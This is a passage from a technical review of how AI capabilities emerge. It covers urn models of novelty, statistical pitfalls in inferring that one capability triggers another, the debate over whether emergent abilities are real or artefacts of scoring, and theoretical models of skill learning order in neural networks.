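Tria and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they combined Taylor's law with shuffling. They compared 100 books, and also cut long records of Last.fm songs, Delicious tags and Twitter hashtags into chunks of equal length. The spread grew roughly in proportion to the mean for tags and hashtags, and faster than that for books and songs. When they mixed the contents of all the books or chunks together and divided them up again, the spread grew only with the square root of the mean in every case. Shuffling within each chunk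 barely affected the tags and hashtags, so their extra spread came from what the chunks contained. An exchangeable urn and a set of different hidden lists would both give that result. Shuffling within each sequence did change the pattern for books and songs, but they did not settle why.

Allegri and colleagues extend the argument from the number of distinct items to how often each one appears. If an item's underlying frequency varies between samples, the variance of its count is the mean plus a multiple of the squared mean. Counts of rare items vary mostly by chance, while counts of common items vary mostly because their underlying frequencies do. Pooling rare and common items makes the standard deviation appear to grow as a power of the mean, with an exponent between 1/2 and 1, which a researcher could mistake for evidence of a particular mechanism.

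In 2018, Tria and colleagues conjectured that an expanding set of possibilities might be necessary for Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws to hold at the same time. They knew of the explanation based on topics but found it unsatisfactory. The later work shows that fixed lists with hidden differences can also produce all three laws, so finding them in AI data would not establish that one capability triggers another.

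### The same probabilities from a fixed list

For exchangeable urns, the difficulty can be proved mathematically. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to one made by choosing a distribution at random once and then drawing from it independently.

In Pólya's original urn, a first red draw raises the chance of red from 1/2 to 2/3. The same numbers arise from a biased coin whose chance of landing red is fixed but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first toss is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the coin is more likely to be one that favours red, so the chance that the next toss is red is again 2/3. The two processes give every possible sequence the same probability, even though the first draw changes the odds of the next one and the first toss only changes what the observer knows about the coin.

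A theorem by John Kingman extends the result to sequences in which new kinds of item keep appearing. For the Poisson–Dirichlet process, the equivalent of the coin is an infinite list of items whose frequencies are chosen at random before the first draw. Finding many distinct items early is evidence that the list contains many rare ones, which makes another novelty more likely. The formula (θ + aD)/(θ + n) describes this process and an urn that gains new colours equally well. Even a perfect fit to any amount of data would therefore not be evidence that one novelty caused another.

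The ordinary urn with triggering is not exchangeable, because a novelty adds more balls than a repeat does. This departure from exchangeability is hard to interpret, since it does not show which novelty added which colour. To establish that A led to B, researchers need evidence about A and B specifically.

### Order, timing and interventions

If capability A consistently appears before capability B, that is weaker evidence of a link between them than it looks. Suppose A is ten times as common as B on a fixed list. Independent draws will then put A first in ten runs out of eleven, so a laboratory that trains a model 20 times has about a 15% chance of seeing A first every time. That chance would be about one in a million if A and B were equally likely to come first.

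Timing can help tell linked novelties from independent jumps. If novelties are drawn independently from one fixed list, the average wait for novelty B after novelty A appears is the same whether A came early or late. If B depends on A, runs that gain A late should also gain B late. A common cause could also produce that pattern, such as some runs learning everything more slowly.

An experimenter can find out whether A helps bring about B by keeping A out of randomly chosen runs and seeing whether B is delayed. Choosing the runs at random ensures that other differences between them aren't systematically related to whether A is kept out. The experiment works only if whatever keeps A out doesn't also remove material that B needs directly.

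The experimenter also has to vary the right thing, because even a randomised change can leave the mechanism unclear. Mazzolini and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3, prompts made of randomly chosen words. Prompts with more distinct words led to replies with more distinct words. The prompt evidently affected the reply, but perhaps only by selecting one of several styles that the model had already learned. The experiment was also about vocabulary rather than new abilities.

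### AI has only one history

Testing Taylor's law requires many histories, but there is only one calendar record of AI progress. A researcher can shuffle that record to test for clustering, but needs other data to measure how much the number of abilities varies between histories.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed are the cleanest substitute. The seed is a number that sets random choices such as the network's starting values and, often, the order of the data. Developers can keep the model size, data and compute the same, which removes the most obvious common causes. With ten runs, an estimate of the spread would typically be off by about a quarter, which is accurate enough to distinguish a spread of 10 from one of 42. But the result would apply only to learning within a training run, and the test would still need a long list of skills.

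Model families from different developers are less suitable because developers copy one another's methods, which makes their histories too similar, and spend different amounts on compute, which makes those histories too different. Comparing fields such as mathematics, coding and image recognition is also a problem because some fields are easier or have more benchmarks, which could produce a spread proportional to the mean without any triggering.

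The urn and its rivals make the following predictions, where A and B are two abilities and A normally comes first.

| Explanation | Growth in the number of novelties | Clustering beyond that in a shuffled record | Spread between histories | Effect on B of keeping A out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Straight line | None | At most the square root of the mean | None |
| Independent draws from one Zipf list | Power law, until a finite list runs out | None | At most the square root of the mean | None |
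| Large fixed urn | Nearly straight at first, then levels off | None | At most the square root of the mean | No delay |
| Common cause | Depends on the cause | Yes, if the cause acts in bursts | Proportional to the mean if its strength varies between histories | None, if the cause stays the same |
| Poisson–Dirichlet process with a above 0 | Power law | None | Proportional to the mean | The formula does not settle it |
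| Urn with triggering, ν below ρ | Power law | Strong only if the urn has themes | Proportional to the mean | B never arrives if only A could bring it in |

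## Do abilities of AI models appear suddenly?

The urn with triggering and the independent-jumps view both assume that an ability arrives at a definite moment, as a colour does when a player first draws it. An ability that improves gradually has no such moment. A researcher can still date its arrival by choosing a pass mark on a test, but the pattern of dates may then reflect the choice of pass marks more than how abilities depend on one another.

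### The case for sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of emergent abilities in language models and gathered dozens of examples from earlier research. In a typical example, models up to a certain size do no better than random guessing, and larger ones do much better. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have had no reason to expect the improvement.

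One graph by Wei and colleagues shows scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of GPT-3, a family of language models from OpenAI, scored close to zero even as training compute grew by several factors of ten. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. As Wei and colleagues pointed out, an ability therefore does not always appear at the same model size. Better training data, for example, might allow smaller models to acquire it.

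Another graph shows results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of broadly the same design, which did better than guessing.

### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

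*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task takes L steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer earns a point, the model's expected score is pᴸ.

On a ten-step task, a model that gets 50% of steps right will get 0.1% of answers right. Raising its accuracy per step to 80% lifts the score to 11%, and raising it to 95% lifts the score to 60%. The second improvement is half the size of the first but adds more than four times as much to the score. On a graph of the score, steady progress per step looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

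The same arithmetic can be applied to GPT-3's addition scores. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If the answers have three digits and mistakes are independent, the models got 22%, 43% and 93% of single digits right, which looks much less like a jump. The largest model is also about thirteen times the size of the middle one, with no model in between to show how quickly the score rose.

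Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also set many more problems, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions. With enough problems, even the smallest models scored above chance.

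Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and found it incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where there are no steps to get wrong. But multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under either multiple-choice scoring or a rule that the answer must match exactly. When they instead used a score based on the probabilities LaMDA gave to the options, its jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared.

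They also deliberately produced an apparent jump by changing how they measured performance. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper itself says only that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it doesn't rule out that others are real.

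A jump caused by scoring can still matter. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so the rise from 11% to 60% is a real change for its user. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows it improving gradually. In the urn model, the answer depends on whether a draw stands for something new the user can do or a new skill in the model. The user has gained something new, but the model may not have acquired a new skill at that point, and someone tracking its accuracy per step could have predicted the jump.

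### Jumps that finer scores do not remove

Some abilities stay flat and then rise even when they are scored more finely. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. They compared the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text.

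On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 11%. Two of these four tests consisted of exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese), and two consisted of mathematical word problems. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability that the models gave to the right option, which stayed at chance until about the same loss.

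This is good evidence that scoring does not explain every case, but it shows a change in slope more than a jump, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold. All four tests also had nearly the same threshold, so they would look like a cluster of new abilities even if the models needed only a general improvement, reflected in the loss, and no ability helped with another. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

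Averages can also hide sudden changes. If a model learns a hundred skills abruptly but at different times, each one lowers the average loss only a little, so the average falls almost smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such changes in a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss on each digit in each answer during training and grouped digits whose loss changed in similar ways. The groups matched the digit's position, such as tens or hundreds, but none matched the skill of carrying a one. Even in the group that came closest, only 51% of the digits involved a carry.

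They then split each loss into parts. Training moves a model's parameters in many directions at once, and their method estimates how much of the fall in loss comes from movement in each direction. When they grouped digits by how these parts changed during training, the best group consisted almost entirely of carries (97%). In 35.5% of the groups, the main change came after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on the undivided loss. A model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for grammar, including a group of cases where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

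The 35.5% figure is weaker evidence of suddenness than it seems. Kangaslahti and colleagues dated each change to the point where the curve bends most sharply, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The figure therefore shows that many changes came late. The evidence that they were abrupt comes from the shapes of the curves. The abrupt changes were in parts of the loss, and the full loss on the same examples was smoother. Both models were tiny, with 9 million and 40 million parameters.

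### When the random seed decides

Studies of scale usually train one model of each size, so they can't show how much their results depend on luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition, using 200 random seeds at each size. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test problems used numbers with 40. At many sizes, some models did well, others failed, and few fell in between.

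A graph based on one seed can therefore jump just because one model falls in the failing group and the next larger one falls in the successful group. On a second task that involved counting, with the same data and settings, one seed produced a sudden jump as the models grew and another produced a nearly straight line.

The share of models that learned addition mostly rose gradually with size. Success first became possible rather suddenly, at three layers in one set of models and at two attention heads per layer in another. (Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model uses at each point in a text.) Most random seeds produced a successful model only at much larger sizes. So the size at which an ability first appears in a single series of models may be neither the smallest size that can support it nor the size that makes it reliable.

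The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with the loss on the worst token in each answer. They also found two groups among larger models, which they did not train from scratch. They took Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters, made 80 versions by randomly resetting its last layers, and trained each one further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored close to zero, which meant they were not giving valid answers. At 10% the versions split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored about 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing among four options. The versions in the higher group had therefore learned the format of the test, but only some of them showed any knowledge of its subjects.

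Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked models during training in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of small models with publicly available checkpoints, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never showed it. It came earlier on average in larger models, and all ten seeds showed it at each of the two largest sizes.

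When performance jumped, several attention heads shifted from spreading attention evenly to focusing on particular earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the checkpoint just before the jump, which recovered most of the missing performance. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, because it shows that the new patterns were nearly enough to produce the ability. But the tasks were simple, each main test used a single prompt, and the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

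Both the urn model and the model of independent jumps assume that abilities arrive abruptly and at random times. These experiments do not favour either model, because they examined each ability separately. To find out whether runs that gain one ability are more likely to gain another, researchers would have to record many abilities in every run. Runs may also vary less than these examples suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports that runs with different seeds generally gain abilities at similar stages of training, although some differ substantially.

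### What to count as an event

Krakauer and colleagues object to describing a jump in a test score as emergence. In the study of complex systems, the word means a reorganisation that makes a simpler description possible. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and volume, without following every molecule. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the term for cases in which a model succeeds at a task and has also formed a new, more compact internal representation. A model that had worked out a general method for addition would qualify, but one that had memorised more sums would not, however quickly its score rose. The change need not be sudden. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers physics, biology and the social sciences, likewise treats novelty as the defining feature and suddenness as optional.

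An urn model that counted internal changes would not depend on pass marks on tests, but these changes can be gradual too. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Its score on new examples rises sharply, but the mechanism behind the rise grows throughout the period when the score is flat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes experiments in which many attention heads changed gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp jump. Researchers may therefore still need a cutoff to date an internal change, and that date may differ from the one a test would give. They also need access to the model's internals at many checkpoints, which outsiders rarely have for the largest models.

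For most AI models, the only events available are threshold crossings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a pass-or-fail ability at scale s as

Aₛ = P(Zₛ > τ)

Here Zₛ is an underlying continuous score, τ (tau) is the pass mark and P is a probability. Aₛ can rise steeply even if Zₛ improves smoothly. By this account, a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump still appears with different metrics, prompts and subsets of questions, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it.

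GPT-3 learned three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters if the pass mark is 5%, but at 175 billion if it is 50%, according to figures that Krakauer and colleagues cite.

Moving the pass mark can also create a cluster. Suppose three tasks take one, five and ten steps, and a model must get every step right. Its accuracy per step starts at 50% and rises by one percentage point a month.

| Task | Month it reaches a 50% pass mark | Month it reaches a 90% pass mark |
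|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | 40 |
| Five steps | 37 | 48 |
| Ten steps | 43 | 49 |

A single cause, accuracy per step, drives all three abilities and improves at the same pace throughout, but the choice of pass mark changes when each ability appears to arrive. With a pass mark of 50%, the first arrives about three years before the other two. With a pass mark of 90%, all three arrive within nine months, which makes it look as if one had opened the way to the others. Using different pass marks for different tasks can even reverse the order, since the five-step task reaches 50% in month 37 and the one-step task doesn't reach 90% until month 40.

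The size of this effect depends on how accuracy improves. If the error rate per step instead starts at 50% and halves every year, the three dates span about three years with either pass mark. A researcher who doesn't know the shape of the accuracy curve can't tell in advance how much a pass mark will distort the record. Shuffling the dates would not reveal this distortion either, because the crossings do lie close together in the record.

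A threshold crossing can count as an event in an urn model if the researcher fixes the pass mark before looking at the dates and the result holds for other reasonable pass marks. Evidence of a matching change inside the AI model makes it more likely that the model has gained a distinct skill. If a finer score rises smoothly and nobody has found an internal change, it is better to analyse the score itself than to treat one point on the curve as a novelty.

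## In theory, are skills learned independently or does one open the way to another?

If a network does gain distinct skills at definite moments, their order might depend only on how often each one is needed in the training data, or some skills might be slow or impossible to learn until others are in place. Theorists have worked out both possibilities in detail and tested them mostly on small networks and artificial tasks, where researchers know which skills there are to learn because they designed the tasks.

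### Skills on separate schedules

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, model skills as learned independently. They assume that predicting text breaks down into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained network learns them in order of use, starting with the most used. The frequencies follow a power law, in which the share of predictions that rely on the kth most used quantum, pₖ, is proportional to k^−(1+s), where s is positive.

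These assumptions are enough to work out how the loss falls. Suppose each prediction relies on a single quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the prediction by a fixed amount Δ. A network that has learned the first K quanta still makes avoidable errors on predictions that rely on the others. Its excess loss, meaning the loss above what a network with every quantum would have, is therefore

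Δ(pₖ₊₁ + pₖ₊₂ + …), summed from k = K.

For large K, the sum is close to the integral of k^−(1+s) from K to infinity, which is K^−s/s. The excess loss therefore falls in proportion to K^−s. If s is 0.4, doubling the number of quanta cuts the excess loss by about 24%.

The number of quanta also follows a power law. Suppose a network needs m examples that use a quantum before it can learn it. Among n training examples, about npₖ use the kth quantum, so the last one the network learns is the one for which npₖ = m. Solving for k gives

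K ∝ (n/m)^(1/(1+s)).

The number of quanta learned follows Heaps' law, growing as the number of examples raised to the power 1/(1+s). Learning one quantum does not open the way to another, because each example is an independent draw from a fixed list of quanta. The only difference from ordinary draws of this kind is that a quantum counts as learned on its mth appearance instead of its first. If s is 1 and m is 100, the network learns about 78 quanta from a million examples and 156 from four million.

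The power changes if the network runs short of parameters before data. Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, in which case K grows in proportion to the size of the network. Under that assumption, keeping one quantum out of a full network would make room for another, so the network would learn the next quantum sooner.

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. The network receives a string of ones and zeros, in which one part indicates the task and the other holds 100 bits. Each task is to compute the parity of three particular bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The network has to learn which three bits matter for each task. With s = 0.4, the most common task came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

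The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. With more data or more neurons, networks learned more tasks, roughly in order of frequency. The order was less regular when the researchers varied network size, possibly because the random starting values influenced which tasks a network learned. They used only one random seed for the experiments that varied the amount of data.

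The 500 tasks were designed to have nothing in common, so the experiment shows that independent skills can produce a smooth loss curve, but not whether language skills are independent. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several. They suggest that most predictions in language draw on many quanta, much as many genes can influence one trait. If so, the assumption of one quantum per prediction would be wrong, but the quanta could still be independent.

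Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, tested independence more directly on a version with five tasks. In their equations, a skill's progress depends only on its own frequency. The time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to that frequency, so the fifth skill should take about 13 times as long as the first. They estimated one number from a network that learned a single task by itself, then used the equations to predict when each of five skills would appear in a network that learned all five together. If the skills had helped or hindered one another much, the prediction would have failed.

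### The Domino effect

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports very different timing for a network trained on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rare task as the common one, and it began to make rapid progress on the rare task just after it finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

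Rarer skills take longer to learn because of how training adjusts the parameters. Each training step calculates the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which Nam and colleagues used in most of their experiments, each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. A skill that is ten times rarer contributes a tenth as much to the gradient, so it takes about ten times as long to learn.

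Liu and colleagues used Adam, a popular method that rescales these steps. SignGD, an extreme relative of Adam, shows the effect most clearly. It moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. At first, the common skill has the larger gradient and determines the direction for nearly every parameter, so the network makes almost no progress on the rare skill. Once the network has learned the common skill, its gradient shrinks to almost nothing. The rare skill then determines the direction, and the steps are as large as before. In a simplified simulation, the rare skill took about twice as long as the common one under SignGD, however rare it was. Adam's results fell between those of SignGD and SGD.

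Liu and colleagues describe the competition with an equation. If uᵢ is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, which starts at 1 and falls to 0, then

duᵢ/dt = −r pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + w),

where r sets the overall speed and w represents wasted effort. Each skill gets a share of the progress that depends on its frequency and on how much of it remains to be learned. With two skills, one ten times as common as the other, and no waste, the common skill gets 91% of the progress at the start. By the time the network has learned all but 1% of it, the rare skill gets 86%.

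Under the Domino timing, where each skill is far rarer than the one before, the nth skill arrives at a time proportional to n. In the quantization model, the time is proportional to n^(1+s). If s is 1, the tenth skill takes 100 times as long as the first in the quantization model, compared with 10 times under the Domino timing. The number of skills then grows as the square root of training time rather than linearly. When real networks were trained on the 500-task problem with the best settings of Adam, the drop in loss was between the two predictions. The exponent of a Heaps-like curve may therefore reflect the training method as much as any link between the skills.

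The common skill delays the rare one, even though the rare one takes off just as the common one is completed, as if it had needed the common skill first. By the equation above, a network that never had to learn the common skill would learn the rare one in about half the time, whereas removing a prerequisite would delay it.

True dependence can produce the same timing. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally common tasks on 32 bits: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network started to learn the four-bit task right after it had mastered the other two. It could have been combining their answers, since the parities of the two pairs determine the parity of all four bits. But parities of more bits also have smaller gradients at the start of training, so competition alone could have delayed the four-bit task until the network had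 learned the other two.

To find out, Liu and colleagues replaced the four-bit task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as hard but shares no bits with the other two tasks. The network learned it much later than the original task, so learning the pairs must have helped with the original.

Recording more training runs would not have answered the question, because competition would also delay the hard task in any run that was slow to finish the easy ones.

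Dependence between skills can also override their frequency in determining which a network learns first. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, each of three skills depended on the one before it, and the first was the rarest. The simulated network still learned them in that order.

### Staircases and leaps

Mathematicians have worked out how much an intermediate skill can reduce the work of learning a later one. They write each input as +1 or −1 and multiply inputs together to get their parity. The product is −1 when an odd number of them are −1.

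In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on two targets with 30 inputs. One target was the product of ten of the inputs. The other was the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to that same product. The network learned the whole sum almost perfectly, including its last term, but made no progress on the product alone.

The lone product is hard to learn because someone who knows nine of its ten inputs still can't guess it. The tenth is equally likely to leave the product unchanged or flip its sign. So a network that has found only some of the right inputs has no lower loss than one that has found none. In the sum, finding x₁ lowers the loss by itself. The network then needs only one more input to learn x₁x₂, and one more after that to learn x₁x₂x₃. Measurements during training showed that the network learned the terms in this order.

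A function has the staircase property if every term with two or more inputs contains another of the function's terms with exactly one fewer input. Abbe and colleagues proved that a specially designed network that learns one layer at a time can learn such functions in a time that grows only as a power of the number of inputs, the number of terms and the range of their sizes.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to staircases with missing steps. Put the terms of a function in the best possible order, and count how many new inputs each one introduces. The largest of these counts is the leap, L. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. If there are d inputs in all, the number of training steps grows roughly as

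d^max(L−1, 1).

Doubling the number of inputs doubles the training time for the three-term sum and quadruples it for x₁x₂x₃ alone. The formula is a conjecture in general, but a version has been proved for a particular class of functions, using a two-layer network and a modified form of SGD.

The savings become enormous for longer products. The table applies the formula to a product of six inputs when d is 100.

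| Function to learn | Leap | Steps according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ alone | 6 | 10,000,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| The full staircase from x₁ to x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 100 |

The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios are informative. A single intermediate term cuts training time by a factor of about a million.

Abbe and colleagues checked the pattern in a network with 100 inputs. The target was the sum of four terms, x₁ and the products of the first five, nine and fourteen inputs, which requires leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in that order, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, with long plateaus between them. In a test with 50 inputs, a network learning x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ found all three relevant inputs in under 5,000 steps, with no plateau.

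In these results, unlike in Kauffman's chemistry, being one step away is a matter of degree. A network can make a leap of four inputs, but with d = 100 that takes about 10,000 times as many steps as a leap of one, possibly more than anyone is willing to run. An intermediate term helps only if it is part of the target, because otherwise learning it would not lower the loss.

### Learning the parts before the whole

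To show that one skill leads to another, an experiment has to leave the simpler skills out of the training data. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ran such an experiment in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They used four simple tasks, each to compute the parity of a different set of four bits out of 64, and a composite task, to compute the parity of all 16 bits in those sets. They trained 40 networks on all five tasks and another 40 on only the composite task.

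Of the networks that practised the parts, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within about 200 million. None of the networks trained only on the composite task learned it within two billion examples, even though just one in five of the first group's examples were of that task.

A network could compute the four small parities in one layer and combine them in the next, so that it never has to handle 16 bits at once. Networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) learned the composite task faster and more often than networks with one hidden layer, where 19 out of 40 succeeded. But practising the parts also helped the networks with one hidden layer, which have no later layer to combine the answers. The parts must therefore also help in some other way, which the experiment doesn't identify.

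Thirteen of the 40 networks failed even with the parts available, so having the prerequisites did not guarantee success. The researchers also warn that the task is contrived. They note that self-driving cars, unlike language models, do not need to learn from a broad body of text, and that in many fields developers can train a specialised model on data from that field alone.

### When a skill needs enough pieces

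A skill may sometimes need many small pieces of knowledge, no single one of which is essential. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied this case by training a small language model on an invented language with rules of grammar and rules about meaning. For example, a man can walk and be tall, but a telephone can't walk. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes such as humans, and each entity appeared with only some of the properties of its class.

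The model produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together. Soon afterwards, its scores jumped on two narrower tasks, unscrambling sentences and building sentences from given words. Later, it began to learn which descriptions suited which entities, including pairs it had not seen in training. Lubana and colleagues conclude that learning the general rules led to the jumps on the narrower tasks. This is plausible because both tasks use the rules, but their evidence is mainly timing, and Liu and colleagues showed how timing can mislead.

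They explain the last stage with percolation, a theory of how scattered connections join up. Each entity and each property is a dot, and an entity is linked to a property when the two appear together in the training data. If "lawyer" and "man" share a property, a model can infer that a lawyer may have the man's other properties too. With few links, the dots form many small clusters, which limits such inferences to a few entities and properties. Once the number of links passes roughly the square root of the number possible, a large share of the dots join into one cluster. For a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that takes only about 400 of the 162,000 possible links.

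The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties should double the training time before the model starts to generalise. Results for matching descriptions to entities agreed with this. For unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions, the time grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties made it eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues could not explain this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

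In this model, links can arrive independently and still produce a burst of new abilities, because one more link may join two large islands and bring many new pairs within reach. An experimenter who withheld one link at a time would probably find no prerequisite, since other links would connect the same islands. Withholding a large share of the links would delay the whole cluster of abilities.

### A frontier of learnable skills

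*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) combines frequency and prerequisites in one theory. At any point in training, a network's frontier consists of the quanta it hasn't learned yet but whose prerequisites it has all learned. This frontier is an adjacent possible for a single training run. When the network learns one of these quanta, that quantum leaves the frontier and others may join.

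The next quantum the network learns is the one on the frontier with the highest priority:

priority of q = p_q / κ_q(I).

The demand, p_q, is the share of training examples that require quantum q. The conditional complexity, κ_q(I), measures how hard q is to learn for a network that already has the quanta in I. It equals the progress the network needs to make divided by how effectively the gradient moves the network in the right direction.

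The formula follows from how gradients add up. Examples that require q push the parameters in a similar direction, while the theory assumes other examples push them in no particular direction on average. Learning speed is therefore proportional to demand, and the time needed is proportional to κ_q(I)/p_q. Minniti and colleagues give the example of a network that has to compute x⁸. Even if every training example requires x⁸, it may be quicker to learn squaring first and then apply it three times.

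Suppose skill A is useful in 10% of examples and has a complexity of 1. Skill B is useful in 20% and has a complexity of 8 before the network learns A, but only 1 afterward. At the start, A has a priority of 0.1 and B has a priority of 0.025, so the network learns A first. Learning A raises B's priority to 0.2. But if B were useful in 90% of examples, its priority at the start would be 0.11, and the network would learn B first.

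Minniti and colleagues observed this reversal in a set of tasks arranged in trees. The task at the top of each tree was to give the parity of two bits. Each task below it, called a child, combined its parent's answer with the parity of two other bits. The networks received the bits, a label for the task and the correct answer, but no information about the trees.

The researchers then varied how often the children appeared in the training data. When each child appeared 1.1 times as often as its parent, networks learned the parent first in all 96 parent–child pairs. They learned the child first in 7 pairs when children appeared twice as often, and in 73 pairs when children appeared five times as often. At the five-to-one ratio, assuming that networks learned each child as a separate task also predicted the loss better than assuming that they built it from the parent.

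Whether one skill is a prerequisite for another therefore also depends on the training data, since these tasks stayed the same and only the mixture of data changed. Minniti and colleagues allow for this by defining prerequisites relative to the data and the route that training actually takes. But this definition makes it hard to say which skills are on the frontier before watching a network learn.

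They also tested how much depth matters, using a larger set of 60 tasks. The time to learn a task was almost inversely proportional to its frequency, and each extra level of depth added about 14%. A task five levels down would take nearly twice as long as an equally common one at the top, while a task ten times rarer would take nearly ten times as long. Depth slowed learning but didn't prevent it, and frequency mattered far more. These learning times are close to those in the quantization model and far from the doubling that Liu and colleagues found with two tasks. Liu and colleagues had also found that skills followed one another cleanly only among the first few, and only when frequencies fell steeply.

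In the only test of the theory outside these tree-shaped tasks, Minniti and colleagues trained a small language model to turn numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They used the model's checkpoints to find groups of examples that it got better at together, and treated these groups as candidate quanta. Later candidates tended to have lower demand and lower priority, as the theory predicts, although the researchers had only a rough measure of complexity. They have not tried the method on ordinary text, and they acknowledge that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many half-learned parts.

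### The frontier and the urn

A frontier can grow in the same way as the urn's stock of undrawn colours. Suppose skills form N₀ trees and every skill has ν+1 children. Learning a skill removes it from the frontier and adds its ν+1 children, so after D skills have been learned the frontier holds N₀ + νD skills. The urn with triggering has the same number of undrawn colours after D novelties.

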